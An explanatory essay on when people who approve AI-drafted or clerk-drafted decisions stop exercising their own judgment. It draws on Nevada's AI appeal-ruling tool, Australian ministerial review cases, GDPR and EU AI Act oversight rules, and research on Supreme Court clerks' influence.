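# When does a human reviewer of AI output stop exercising judgment?

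## What does it mean for a reviewer to stop judging?

Many organisations now let an AI system prepare a decision and require a person to approve it before it takes effect. Nevada's employment agency is buying such a system from Google for appeals against rulings on unemployment benefits. A referee holds a hearing and takes evidence from all sides. The software then goes through the hearing record, the documents and the relevant law and writes the ruling, and the referee signs it off. According to The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical*, the software takes about five minutes to do work that takes a person between 10 minutes and several hours, and the referee's check adds 10 to 30 minutes. In trials on old appeals, the software sometimes cited the wrong Nevada law and missed some of the documents. The agency's director, Christopher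 Sewell, said both faults had been fixed.

The contract requires that state workers judge the tool's decision correct nine times out of ten. If the tool only just met that standard, a referee with forty drafts in the queue would have about four wrong ones, with nothing to identify them. Nevada DETR's *Transforming Public Service* (2025) says that referees keep "complete decision-making authority". Whether they use it depends on what happens to those four drafts. In March 2026 the tool was still some weeks from launch, though *Wrong answers, faster*, an opinion column in The Nevada Independent, describes it as already in place. Skip Daly, a state senator who opposes the tool, warned, "You get used to it, and then you get comfortable with it."

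A reviewer, or overseer, is the person who must approve a draft, which may be a ruling, a diagnosis, a piece of code or a bare recommendation. A reviewer cedes judgment when they approve a draft but would also have approved a materially wrong one. Oversight is nominal when a human approves every decision on paper but does not affect which decisions the organisation makes. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) warn that badly designed oversight creates an illusion of control, because it leaves people responsible for preventing harm without the means to do so.

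Much AI output already passes through some form of human approval. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in April 2026 that AI generates 75 percent of the company's new code, up from 50 percent the previous autumn, according to Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company's new code is AI-generated* (2026). Kanchwala's *Today, 75% Of All New Code At Google Is Now AI-Generated* (2026) reports that engineers approve that code. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) sampled almost a million actions that AI agents took through the company's programming interface, such as running code or sending an email, and estimated that 73 percent had a human in the loop in some way. That category is loose, the actions all come from one company's traffic, and Anthropic's own model classified them.

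### People who sign what others have written

Courts have had a similar arrangement for about a century. A law clerk is a lawyer whom a judge or court employs to research and draft. The clerk ordinarily reads the file, researches the law, writes a memorandum for the judge, discusses the case with the judge and drafts a judgment, which the judge corrects and signs. Staff lawyers do similar work for a whole court, often on routine appeals, and may send the judges a proposed ruling along with the file. In arbitration, the parties to a dispute appoint private individuals to settle it, and a tribunal secretary assists these arbitrators. The secretary keeps the timetable, handles correspondence and exhibits, summarises each side's arguments, and may draft parts of the award, which is the arbitrators' ruling.

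The influence of these assistants depends on local custom. *Does Delegation of Drafting Duties to Law Clerks Result in Judgments* (Mascini and Holvast, 2023) contrasts the United States Supreme Court, where the Justices pick clerks who typically stay for one year, with the Netherlands, where the courts employ the clerks, often permanently, and administrative judges leave most of the drafting to them. The Dutch administrative judgments published in 2020 involved 322 judges and 519 clerks. At the Court of Justice of the European Union, some assistants have worked there for more than twenty years, longer than the judges they serve. Mascini and Holvast quote an insider from an earlier interview study who said that these long-serving assistants no longer accept editing suggestions, and that the judge does not notice because he trusts them so much.

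Judges and arbitrators therefore have the longest record of signing drafts that others wrote. The record is also unusually open, because courts publish reasons, losing parties have a motive to find out who wrote them, and scholars have spent decades interviewing the people involved and analysing the texts. But clerks differ from AI systems, and a judge who has worked with a clerk for years knows that clerk's habits and can hold the clerk to account.

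### Writing, influencing and deciding

People who complain about clerks, like those who complain about AI, tend not to distinguish between writing a text, influencing a conclusion and making a decision.

Suppose a judge hears a case, reaches a conclusion, tells the clerk the outcome and the reasons, and checks the resulting text against both. This judge has delegated only the writing. But the American judge and scholar Richard Posner, whose argument Mascini and Holvast set out, wrote that delegation "transforms the judge from a draftsman to an editor". He held that judges work out what they think partly by writing it down, so a judge who only edits may deliberate less. Posner also thought that inexperienced clerks, unsure of themselves, lean on citations and stock phrases. Mascini and Holvast tested that idea on the Dutch judgments and found that more experienced clerks did co-sign texts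 with fewer legal references and less standard wording, although the texts were longer, which the theory did not predict. A clerk's experience therefore seems to affect how a judgment is written, but this does not show that the clerk decided the case.

A person or tool can influence a judge's decision without drafting any of it. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) explain in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that a judge who sees a "high risk" score beside a defendant's name will tend to notice the facts that fit it. Influence is not a fault in itself, since judges are supposed to listen to counsel and to colleagues. In the Dutch courts, how much influence judges allow a clerk depends largely on their confidence in the clerk's professionalism. If a judge reads the file and finds a clerk's memorandum persuasive, the clerk has influenced the outcome, but the judge has still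 decided the case.

If a reviewer would have signed the draft whatever it concluded, the drafter made the decision. This is hard to tell from outside. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a briefing from the European Union's data protection supervisor (EDPS), cites a tool that police in Durham, England, used to sort suspects by their risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final say and frequently followed the tool. The EDPS treats this as a classic case of excessive deference, but officers who checked the tool's advice would also have followed it frequently if it was mostly sound.

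### The working test

A reviewer who approves a draft has ceded judgment if they would also have approved it had it been materially wrong in a way the file showed. This is true even if the actual draft was perfect.

Suppose a Nevada draft rejects an appeal because the claimant filed late, but the file holds a dated receipt proving otherwise. A referee who would have signed that draft did not really judge the sound one before it either. The word "materially" excludes spelling mistakes and clumsy phrasing; the error has to change the outcome or invalidate a reason the outcome depends on. The words "in a way the file showed" exclude errors nobody could have caught, such as a skilful forgery, so the reviewer isn't blamed for them. The file means everything the reviewer could consult, including whatever the draft left out.

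A yes or no answer is often too crude. The same referee might reliably catch a wrong statute but consistently miss an overlooked document, in which case it is more accurate to say that the referee judges the law and leaves the facts to the AI. The test also sets a fairly low bar because it covers only approvals. A reviewer who refused every draft would never let a wrong one through, but would be of no use. The most demanding standard that Gaube and colleagues describe requires the reviewer to intervene on bad outputs and rely on good ones, so that person and machine together do better than either alone.

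A reviewer can be willing to take the blame for an output without having judged it. Under the State of Oregon's *Human in the loop documentation* (2026), a reviewer should be able to say honestly, before releasing an output, "I am responsible for this." Someone could say that sincerely without having opened the file. The statement may make people more careful, but it identifies who will answer for an error without showing whether anyone would have caught it.

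### What passing the test takes

Sterz and colleagues argue that a person overseeing a system is effective only if they have the power to change what happens, sufficient knowledge of the situation, control over their own actions, and intentions that fit the role. In practice, someone who reviews drafts needs all five of these: access to the underlying material, enough time, competence in the subject, authority to refuse, and a view they have actually formed.

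Access has to include the source material, not just the AI's draft. When the Nevada tool overlooked documents in testing, a reader could hardly have noticed the gap from its drafts alone. A referee who had held the hearing might remember the missing exhibit, but an expert who had only the draft could not know about it, even with unlimited time.

A reviewer can have all the necessary information on the screen and still lack the time to judge it. The EDPS describes content moderators who have only seconds to assess material that software has flagged. That may be enough time to confirm what a picture contains, but it is much less likely to be enough to decide whether the picture breaks a rule.

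The same briefing illustrates missing competence with a Basque tool that scores the risk of severe violence by an intimate partner. Judges and police officers had the power to depart from the scores, but reportedly often lacked the training to interpret them and sometimes followed them without critical evaluation. Sterz and colleagues similarly argue that a doctor who knows a disease well can better tell when a system has misdiagnosed it.

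Authority is the condition that organisations most easily grant on paper and withhold in practice. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish employment offices used an algorithm that sorted job seekers into three categories. Advisors could formally override it, but some local managers discouraged or forbade them from doing so. The advisors were also short of time and training, so the case doesn't isolate the effect of lacking authority. Sterz and colleagues use "pseudo-options" for choices that only seem to make a difference, like a disconnected stop button. Milder pressures may have a similar effect. A reviewer may approve a draft despite doubts if refusing it means writing a report and approving it takes one click. Lack of choice also seems to change how people see their own part in events. *Don't blame me* (2026) describes an experiment on overseeing drones in which participants without a meaningful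 choice felt less knowledgeable, and less causally connected to a crash, than participants who had one. These findings are about feelings and don't show whether the participants also looked less carefully.

Finally, a reviewer can have everything needed to judge and not do it. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, a computer compared tax records with the income that welfare recipients had declared, and the agency sent out debt notices based on the differences. According to the EDPS, the staff had the theoretical power and understanding to override the system, but their targets rewarded volume over accuracy and many processed the notices without proper review. Whether a reviewer formed a view is the hardest condition to check from outside, because a view leaves no trace unless the reviewer records it. Regulators' lists tend to focus on the other conditions. For example,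 ICO's *Human review*, guidance from the United Kingdom's data protection regulator, lists knowledge, experience, authority and independence.

A common reason reviewers form no view is automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's recommendation even when available evidence shows it is wrong. Sterz and colleagues adopt an older description of it, in which people use the machine's output "as a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". The bias is most likely with a system that works well, so laziness is a poor explanation. When a system is reliable, it is reasonable to spend one's attention elsewhere, and each check that finds nothing makes the next seem more like a waste of time. The psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey called the result "learned carelessness". Automation bias differs from ceding judgment, because a reviewer may resist the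 bias in any given case, and reviewers also cede judgment for reasons unrelated to trust in machines, such as a quota or a hostile manager.

### Why agreement proves nothing

A careful reviewer and a careless one both approve a correct draft. They differ only on wrong drafts, and a better system produces fewer of those. Suppose a reviewer catches every error, and the tool is right nine times in ten, with its errors falling at random. The reviewer has about a 12 percent chance of approving twenty drafts in a row. If the tool is right 99 times in 100, the chance is about 82 percent. A reviewer who approves drafts without reading them will approve all twenty, so with a good tool, a long run of approvals is weak evidence that the reviewer is careful.

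Disagreement doesn't prove judgment either. Sterz and colleagues note that people sometimes override accurate outputs because they trust the system too little or themselves too much, and that people in badly designed jobs may overwrite outputs just to feel needed. A reviewer who changed one in ten drafts at random would have a respectable override rate (the share of drafts changed or rejected) but would still let most of the wrong ones through.

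A blind approval can therefore produce a correct outcome. If all twenty drafts were right, all twenty claimants got the result the law gave them, and a referee who signed without reading did them no visible harm. But the referee contributed nothing to those results and would not protect a twenty-first claimant whose draft was wrong. The regulator's early guidance allowed for this ambiguity. As Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019) summarises it, organisations should flag reviewers who routinely agree with the system and also cannot show that they genuinely assessed its outputs.

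## What does the law require of someone who signs a decision drafted by a person or a machine?

Immigration ministers in Australia decide some visa cases personally, but they rarely write the decisions. Officials send the minister a brief containing a short submission on the case and the options, a draft statement of reasons ready to sign, and the supporting documents. People who lost their visas have argued in court that the minister signed without considering the case. Because the government disclosed emails and signed pages in these disputes, judges could sometimes work out almost to the minute how much time the minister had. The cases therefore show with unusual precision how much attention the law requires from someone who signs another person's draft.

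### The Australian ministers

The test these cases use comes from a dispute over a bridge to Hindmarsh Island in South Australia. In July 1994 Robert Tickner, the minister for Aboriginal affairs, banned its construction for 25 years to protect an area significant to Aboriginal people. The statute allowed a ban only if the minister had first considered a report on the area and the public's written representations attached to it, and he could not delegate that task. He received the report and representations on a Friday and signed the ban on the Saturday. His lawyers said that he had read the report, and that an adviser had read the representations and told him the report reflected them adequately. The Federal Court of Australia recorded in a later case that part of the supporting material was in two envelopes marked "To be read by women only".

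In *Tickner v Chapman* (1995), the Federal Court of Australia upheld a ruling that the ban was invalid, partly because the minister had not considered the representations. Chief Justice Black wrote that considering a document involves "an active intellectual process" directed at it. The minister did not have to read every word, and his staff could help, but the statute required him to consider each representation, and urgency did not lower the standard. Justice Kiefel was stricter about summaries, reasoning that a minister who read only a summary would be considering someone else's view of the representations.

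More than twenty years later, in *Carrascalao v Minister for Immigration and Border Protection* (2017), the Federal Court of Australia had to decide whether a minister had spent too little time on a decision. On 14 December 2016, the court had set aside the minister's cancellation of two men's visas and ordered their immediate release from immigration detention. Both had come to Australia as children, and the minister had relied on their past ties to motorcycle gangs. His department expected to lose and was preparing new briefs before the ruling. About four hours after the ruling, with both men still in detention, the minister cancelled the visas again, seven minutes apart.

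The briefs ran to about 330 and 370 pages. Officials emailed them at 7:43 and 7:37 pm, and the minister signed the decisions at 8:18 and 8:25. Allowing five minutes for printing, the judges calculated that he had at most 30 minutes for the first man's case and, if he used all of that, at most 13 for the second. He had no more than 43 minutes for both, however he divided the time.

In 43 minutes, the minister might just have read the essential papers, since the two submissions and two sets of draft reasons came to 41 pages. The judges still found the time insufficient, because he also had to understand those pages, decide whether he needed the attachments, and weigh the removal of two men who had families in Australia and no right to be heard beforehand. The reasons he signed, without changing a word, repeatedly stated that he had "considered" or "had regard to" some matter. The judges said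 that such statements should not be mere formulae, and that forming so many states of mind would have taken considerable time. They accepted that he might sincerely have believed he had given the cases full consideration, but his belief did not settle whether he had.

The judges rejected a narrower complaint, that the minister had ignored a few pages from one man's solicitor, because the minister could have taken in so little material. Donnelly (2018) agrees that the minister failed to consider the cases as a whole, but finds it paradoxical that the court went to some lengths to credit him with an active intellectual process elsewhere. The findings are compatible, though, because a person can absorb a three-page letter and still fail to weigh a 370-page case.

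In the next case, the parties disputed how long the minister had spent reading. Frederick Chetcuti had arrived from Malta in 1948, aged two, and had served 24 years in prison for murdering his wife. The minister agreed to let a court quash his first cancellation of Chetcuti's visa and planned to cancel it again at once. On 14 August 2017, staff put a brief of about 130 pages on his desk at 9:16 am. His office learned of the court's order at 10:14, and he signed at 10:25. The government conceded that 11 minutes would have been too short, but argued that he could have started reading at 9:16.

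In *Chetcuti v Minister for Immigration and Border Protection* (2019), two of the three Federal Court of Australia judges concluded that the minister had probably started work on the decision after 10:14. They relied partly on a sentence in the record he signed, which said that he had considered all the information provided by Chetcuti or on his behalf. There was no such information, because nobody had told Chetcuti that a new decision was coming. The judges reasoned that a minister with enough time to read the brief properly would probably have noticed the mistake and corrected it. They also held it against the government that it had not called the liaison officer, who probably knew when the minister began. They drew on *Burgess* (2018), in which a minister lost after spending at most 15 minutes on a similar decision.

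After Chetcuti won, the minister cancelled his visa again, spending about an hour on the decision. Chetcuti challenged that decision too, alleging among other things that the reasons contained several errors. In 2020 the Federal Court of Australia found that he had not shown that the minister failed to consider the case.

### When the minister reads only the summary

None of these disputes settled whether a minister had to look at the underlying documents at all. Joseph McQueen, an American citizen, had lost his visa automatically after a prison sentence and asked the minister to restore it. In April 2021 the minister refused. He had read the department's 13-page submission and its 15 pages of draft reasons, but none of the other 213 pages. Those included McQueen's handwritten request, letters from his partner and the children in his care, and a parole board's finding that he would not present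 an unacceptable risk to the community. The government's proof of the decision was a photograph of a ring binder, open at the signed page, on someone's lap in a car.

Two lower courts ruled for McQueen. The second observed that his plea might make a different impression in his own handwriting, in answer to the form's question. All seven judges of the High Court of Australia ruled for the minister in *Minister for Immigration, Citizenship and Multicultural Affairs v McQueen* (2024). Five of them held in a joint judgment that the minister could rely on a summary alone, so long as it was accurate and fully covered the essential content. They did not doubt that the originals might have made a different impression, but did not consider this a legal error.

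Their reasoning is that a minister holds an office and decides with the help of everyone who serves in it, so the law treats the officials' knowledge and mistakes as the minister's own. If the officials leave out an important fact that the minister is bound to consider, the minister has failed to consider it, and the decision can be invalid even if the minister never knew about the fact. McQueen's lawyers had not identified any error or omission in the summary.

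In the reasons he signed, the minister falsely said that he had considered McQueen's representations and the documents supporting them. The High Court of Australia declined to accept the statement as accurate, but its falsity was not enough to undo the decision. A false sentence had helped the judges in Chetcuti's case infer how long the minister had read. In McQueen's case, everyone by then accepted what the minister had read, and the law did not require him to read more. The High Court repeated that a minister may adopt an official's draft reasons only if they are the real reasons for the decision.

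A year later a single judge applied this to a much larger brief. Victoria Po'oi had moved from New Zealand as an infant and later went to prison for offences including kidnapping. A tribunal restored her visa in what it called a finely balanced case, but the minister, Andrew Giles, overruled it on Sunday 2 June 2024. His brief had 414 pages, including 111 attachments. He wrote below his signature that he had spent 1 hour and 40 minutes on the submission and attachments. Po'oi's lawyer argued that nobody could actively consider so much in that time.

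In *Po'oi v Minister for Immigration, Citizenship and Multicultural Affairs* (2025), a Federal Court of Australia judge disagreed. He read the certificate to mean only that Giles had considered as much of the material as he thought necessary. Po'oi's lawyer accepted that the minister did not have to read every word, but could not say how much he did have to read. An official who had assembled the briefs that weekend also gave evidence. She said that in another case Giles had found an audio recording among the attachments, asked for a transcript, and put the brief aside until he had one.

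### What separates the cases

| Case | What the minister did | Result | What mattered most |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Tickner* (1995) | Left the representations to an adviser | Decision fell | The statute required him to consider each one |
| *Carrascalao* (2017) | Spent at most 43 minutes on two briefs, about 700 pages | Decisions fell | Emails fixed the time available |
| *Chetcuti* (2019) | Probably spent no more than 11 minutes on about 130 pages | Decision fell | The government conceded that 11 minutes was too short |
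| *McQueen* (2024) | Read 28 pages and left 213 unread | Decision stood | Nobody showed a fault in the summary |
| *Po'oi* (2025) | Certified 1 hour 40 minutes on 414 pages | Decision stood | The challenger could not prove inattention |

To some extent, ministers did better in court when they had more time to read. The time available averaged under four seconds per page of the brief in *Carrascalao*, about five in *Chetcuti* and between fourteen and fifteen in *Po'oi*. But the minister in *McQueen* won without reading most of the pages. The courts have not set a minimum reading time, and *Po'oi* warns that trying to calculate one would lead judges to guess how fast a minister reads and which pages matter.

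The accuracy of the summary matters more. A minister who reads a complete summary has the case in front of him. *Carrascalao* had already listed three limits on relying on a summary. A seriously deficient summary suggests that the minister did not decide properly. An argument may lose its force when summarised, though a bare fact usually doesn't. And a minister must take account of advice in the brief to look at a particular document personally. *McQueen* kept these limits but made them harder to use. Two of its judges wrote that the challenger must point to something in the original material so important that missing it meant missing the case. Differences of wording, handwriting, tone or emotional effect would not be enough in a case like McQueen's.

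The burden of proof favours the minister. The person challenging the decision has to show that the minister did not consider it, and the court in *Carrascalao* said that judges would need clear evidence to find this. Such evidence existed in that case because a court had ordered two releases at a known time and a chain of emails followed. A minister who took an ordinary file home for the weekend and signed it unread would leave no such evidence. Ministers also rarely testify. Judges sometimes hold that against the government, as they did in *Carrascalao*, but the judge in *Po'oi* refused to because the minister had worked through the Sunday and certified his time.

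The statutes differ as well. The heritage law in *Tickner* expressly required the minister to consider the report and the representations. The provision in *McQueen* implied a duty to consider what McQueen had written but did not specify how. The provision in *Po'oi* called for the minister to judge the national interest and named no document, which left him to decide what was relevant.

The law changed between 2019 and 2024 partly because the government argued differently. In Chetcuti's case its lawyer expressly conceded that the minister could not read only the summary and the drafts, and had to read at least most of the attached documents. In McQueen's case the government contested that point and won. If it had done the same in Chetcuti's case, the question would have been whether 11 minutes was enough for a seven-page submission and 11 pages of reasons. That is still fast for a decision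 to deport a man of about seventy who had lived in Australia since he was two, but it is less obviously too short.

McQueen's minister still relied on his officials to summarize the documents faithfully. If they had left out the parole board's finding, he could not have noticed, because he never opened the documents. The law allows this and relies on later correction, since McQueen could have compared the summary with his own papers and gone to court over the omission. That protects people who have the papers, a lawyer and time, but not someone who never learns what the summary said.

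### Asking the decider

In the United States, the Supreme Court has largely stopped challengers from questioning officials about how they reached a decision. It did so in a dispute about the fees of livestock traders. In 1933 the Secretary of Agriculture, Henry Wallace, set maximum rates for agencies at the Kansas City stockyards. The agencies alleged that he had signed the order without hearing or reading the evidence or their arguments. In *Morgan v. United States* (1936), the Court held that they were entitled to try to prove this. Chief Justice Hughes wrote that "the one who decides must hear", by which he meant that the officer who made the decision had to consider and appraise the evidence, though an examiner could take it and subordinates could sift and analyse it.

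Wallace then testified that he had read parts of the transcript, which ran to some 10,000 pages, to get the gist. He had taken home and read the agencies' written arguments and a transcript of the oral arguments, and had discussed the proposed findings with his officials. He called the order his own independent conclusion, based on what the officials had found. The Court struck down the order in 1938, but for another reason. The agencies had never had a fair chance to learn the government's case against them and answer it.

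By 1941 the dispute had reached the Court for the fourth time, and lawyers had again questioned Wallace at length about how he had studied the record and whom he had consulted. The Court ruled that the trial judge should not have permitted the questioning. It reasoned that nobody may cross-examine a judge about how he reached a judgment, and that an official who decides cases deserves the same respect. But in *Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971) the Court allowed such questions after a strong showing of bad faith or improper behaviour, or where the official had left no formal findings that could explain the decision. Arbitrators also have a duty to decide personally, and judges who copy one side's text draw a related complaint.

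So an American official must consider the evidence, but a challenger normally may not ask whether they did. There are good reasons for this rule. If every losing party could make officials testify, they would have little time for other work, and those who expected cross-examination might stop discussing cases frankly with their staff. Testimony also might not help much. Wallace described his order as an independent conclusion based on other people's findings, which would fit a careful reviewer as well as a deferential one.

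The remaining evidence is outward traces, such as the time between receiving a file and signing it, the number of pages, mistakes the signer left uncorrected, changes to the draft, and questions sent back to the drafter. A very short time is strong evidence against a reviewer, since nobody can weigh 130 pages in a few minutes, but a long time is only weak evidence in the reviewer's favour, because the file may have sat unread.

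A time certificate like the one Giles signed has the same weakness. It is better than no record, and it helped to distinguish his case from Chetcuti's, where nobody had recorded when the reading began. But it is the signer's own statement, and it doesn't show which pages he read. The minister in McQueen's case had also signed a statement about his reading, and it was false. The request for a transcript is stronger evidence, even though it concerned a different case, because a person who signs without reading has no reason to ask for one. An organisation that wants to be able to prove that its reviewers paid attention would do better to keep their queries and corrections than to have them certify how long they spent reading.

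### When a machine makes the recommendation

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, has applied since May 2018. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way, as a refused loan or a lost job might. An organisation may make such decisions only if a contract with the person requires it, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. If it relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

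Article 22 applies only to decisions that are "solely" automated, so an organisation could try to escape it by hiring someone to click "approve". In joint guidelines finalised in 2018, the EU's data protection regulators wrote that an organisation cannot avoid the article by "fabricating human involvement". If an employee routinely applies the machine's output without any influence on the result, the decision still counts as solely automated. To count as human involvement, the review must be more than a token gesture. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

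These criteria overlap with what any reviewer of drafts needs, but they mostly concern the reviewer's position. A personnel file can show that someone was competent and had the power to refuse. It is harder to show that they actually influenced results, because a good reviewer of a good system rarely changes anything.

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, scores people on how likely they are to repay loans and sells the scores to lenders. A bank refused a woman a loan after receiving her score. She asked SCHUFA to explain the score, but it gave her only general information, saying that its weightings were a trade secret. It also argued that the bank made the decision. In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that producing the score was itself an automated decision under Article 22 if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found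 that a low score led to refusal in almost all cases.

The judges were worried about a gap in the law. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, the woman could not have learned from the bank how SCHUFA had calculated her score, because the bank generally would not know. SCHUFA did know, but the rules on automated decisions would not have required it to tell her. After the ruling, Article 22 still applies to the score when a loan officer signs the decision, if the bank relies heavily enough on the score.

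The Court did not say how heavily a bank must rely on a score before it "draws strongly" on it. Suppose one bank's staff check every score against the applicant's papers and nearly always agree because the scores are sound, while another bank's staff check nothing. Both banks would show the same pattern of refusals, and the ruling would cover both if "draws strongly" refers to that pattern. If it refers to how the staff reach their conclusions, someone has to find out what they do with the score, and the ruling gives no method for that.

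Eight months earlier, a Dutch court had looked at the reviewers themselves. Uber had deactivated the accounts of several drivers it suspected of fraud. Its software flagged the suspicious activity, but the company said that staff in a specialist team investigated each case and that two of them had to agree before it removed a driver. A court in Amsterdam accepted this as human involvement in 2021, but in April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that Uber had not shown the human part to be much more than a purely symbolic act. The company had not made clear what qualifications and knowledge the staff had, and nobody had spoken to the drivers before deciding.

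Two signatures therefore proved no more than one would have. Uber claimed that people had made the decisions but could not support this with facts about who they were and what they had done. The court did not need to find that the employees had approved everything put in front of them, and it made no such finding. An Australian minister in the same position would have been given the benefit of the doubt.

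### The British and European rules in 2026

Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the European Union, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D. The new articles took effect on 5 February 2026 and do not apply to earlier decisions, according to Erskine-Fox in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. They define a solely automated decision as one taken with "no meaningful human involvement", a definition the European text left to regulators and judges. *Automated individual decision-making* (2018), the matching provision for police and other law enforcement bodies, was amended by the 2025 Act and also requires anyone applying this test to consider how far profiling produced the decision. Profiling means using personal data automatically to evaluate or predict something about a person, such as their reliability or health.

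The Act also made it easier for organisations to use automated decisions. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance* quotes the ICO, the data protection regulator, as describing a move from a prohibition with exceptions to "a right of challenge with safeguards". Organisations must tell people about the decisions, let them make representations, and provide human intervention and a way to contest the outcome. Stricter conditions remain for sensitive data, such as health or ethnic origin. A British company that may automate a decision openly has less reason to use a nominal reviewer to pretend that a person made it, though the pretence would still let it avoid the safeguards.

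The ICO's guidance, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), is still a draft. It was published for consultation on 31 March and will feed into a statutory code of practice. The law firm Edwin Coe, in its commentary *AI and recruitment*, expected the final version later in 2026 and described software that screens CVs and ranks candidates as a textbook case of automated decision-making. According to Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*, a human must be able to influence the decision before it takes effect and have the authority to change it. A manager who looks at rejected candidates only after the system has turned them away would fail this test. The ICO has separately advised organisations to test their reviewers. Its draft *ADM impact assessment* (2026) reports evidence that organisations apply meaningful human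 involvement inconsistently.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires developers to design "high-risk" AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. This category includes many systems used in hiring, credit scoring, public benefits, policing, migration and the courts. The person overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, stop the system, and remain aware of automation bias, which the article names. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. Under Article 26, the organisation using a high-risk system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

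Article 14 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and the member states' governments agreed that year to postpone it. It will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including those named above, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. It will require conditions that allow a reviewer to exercise judgment, including training, authority and a working stop button. A company could meet all these requirements and still employ a reviewer who approves whatever appears on the screen. Telling reviewers about automation bias also doesn't guarantee that they will resist it.

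### Human drafts and machine drafts compared

Australian law and the GDPR differ most in who bears the burden of proof. Australian courts presume that the minister properly considered the decision, and the challenger must prove otherwise. Under the GDPR, organisations must show that they comply, and Uber lost because it could not. An organisation that wants to rely on human review of machine output in Europe therefore needs records of that review. An Australian minister may be better off with few records, since emails supplied most of the case against the minister in *Carrascalao*.

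In the Australian cases, the courts examine how a minister signed one particular decision. If the signing was inadequate, the decision does not stand, but the minister may take more time and sign again, as happened to Chetcuti. European regulators look mainly at the standing arrangement for review, meaning who reviews, with what powers and on what information. They can therefore find a badly designed process before anyone proves that a particular decision was wrong, but they can also approve a well-designed process in which the reviewers have stopped paying attention.

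McQueen and the European guidelines differ most on summaries. In McQueen, the minister read only 28 pages, written by other people, and the High Court accepted that. Under the European guidelines, a reviewer should consider all the relevant data, so if software had written those pages, a minister who read nothing else would have trouble meeting the standard. Yet he would have done the same work and had the same chance of noticing an omission.

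The best defence of treating human and machine drafts differently is that the reviewer of a machine's draft may be the only person who ever considers the case. When officials prepare a brief, at least one person has presumably read the file and thought about it, and the minister's signature adds to that person's judgment. The defence is weaker where officials work from templates or under heavy quotas. It also does not help a department that has software write its summaries and then relies on *McQueen*, because the High Court's reasoning depends on the knowledge and experience of the people who serve the minister.

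Neither body of law directly tests whether the reviewer would have refused a bad draft. The closest is *McQueen*, under which a challenger must find something important that the summary left out. But this can expose a careless signature only after someone notices that a wrong draft was signed. A minister who reads a hundred accurate summaries and never checks one against the file may have acted lawfully every time, even though nobody knows whether he would have caught a bad one.

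## How much do clerks and tribunal secretaries decide, and what can show it?

William Rehnquist, who clerked at the United States Supreme Court and later became its chief justice, dismissed the idea of the clerk as "a legal Rasputin" who swayed the Court's decisions. He thought it unreasonable to suppose that an eminent middle-aged lawyer would abandon his views because "a stripling clerk" told him to. Other former clerks have described changing a justice's mind in famous cases. Both accounts are hard to rely on, since clerks may exaggerate their importance and judges have reasons to play it down. Researchers and losing parties have therefore looked for outside evidence in judges' votes, the hours each person bills, the style of the text and copied passages.

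### Votes

Supreme Court justices vote publicly, and most of their clerks stay for only a year. If clerks influence votes, a justice should vote a little more conservatively in years with more conservative clerks. But justices choose their clerks, so a justice who gradually becomes more liberal will probably hire more liberal clerks and cast more liberal votes. The clerks will then seem to have caused a change that would have happened without them.

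Bonica, Chilton and colleagues (2019), in *Legal Rasputins*, got around this problem by using the timing of hiring. They set out the reasoning in an earlier version of the study, *Influence and Ideology in the American Judiciary* (2017). Justices normally pick their clerks one or two terms in advance, so the clerks who start in 2015 reflect what the justice thought in about 2014. If the justice's views then shift unpredictably, the shift can affect the votes cast in 2015 but not the choice of clerks for that year. The researchers compared each justice's record from one term to the next:

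change in share of conservative votes = β × change in clerks' conservatism + long-term trend + new shift in the justice's views

β is the effect of the clerks. The estimate is sound if the new shift in a justice's views is unrelated to the change in clerks, which is plausible because justices hire clerks in advance. It would be wrong if justices foresaw how their views would change and hired accordingly, or if clerks adapted their politics to the justice's between being hired and starting work.

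The researchers measured the clerks' politics using public records of their political donations, which they placed on a scale from liberal to conservative. More than 70 percent of the clerks had donated, compared with about 5 percent of the public. The votes came from cases decided between 1960 and 2009. Since the donation records begin in 1979, the measure for the earliest clerks is based on donations they made many years after leaving the Court.

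In the 2017 version, a justice cast about 4 percent more conservative votes in a term with their most conservative clerks than in a term with their most liberal ones. In a term of 75 cases, that is at most three votes. The effect was larger in cases that closely divided the justices (12 percent), high-profile cases (17 percent) and legally significant cases (22 percent). The published article also describes the influence as modest overall but substantial in these kinds of cases.

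The researchers think clerks persuade justices rather than decide for them, because this pattern fits persuasion better. If justices handed over decisions, they would presumably hand over the dull ones, so clerks' politics would matter most in minor cases. A clerk who argues with the justice should succeed most when the justice is unsure and the clerk cares about the result.

The inference is reasonable but not conclusive. Clerks also summarise the arguments and research the law, and a clerk with strong views about an abortion case has the most reason to slant the summary in that case. The justice would then study the case closely but still decide on a distorted version of it. Bonica and colleagues acknowledge that clerks may do both, and that the secrecy of judges' chambers makes the two hard to separate.

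The 4 percent also measures only influence that follows political lines, not the share of cases that clerks decide. A clerk who overlooks a precedent in a tax case may change the result without making the justice's record look more liberal or more conservative. The study does not cover the petitions that clerks review when the Court chooses which cases to hear, because a case the Court declines produces no vote on the merits.

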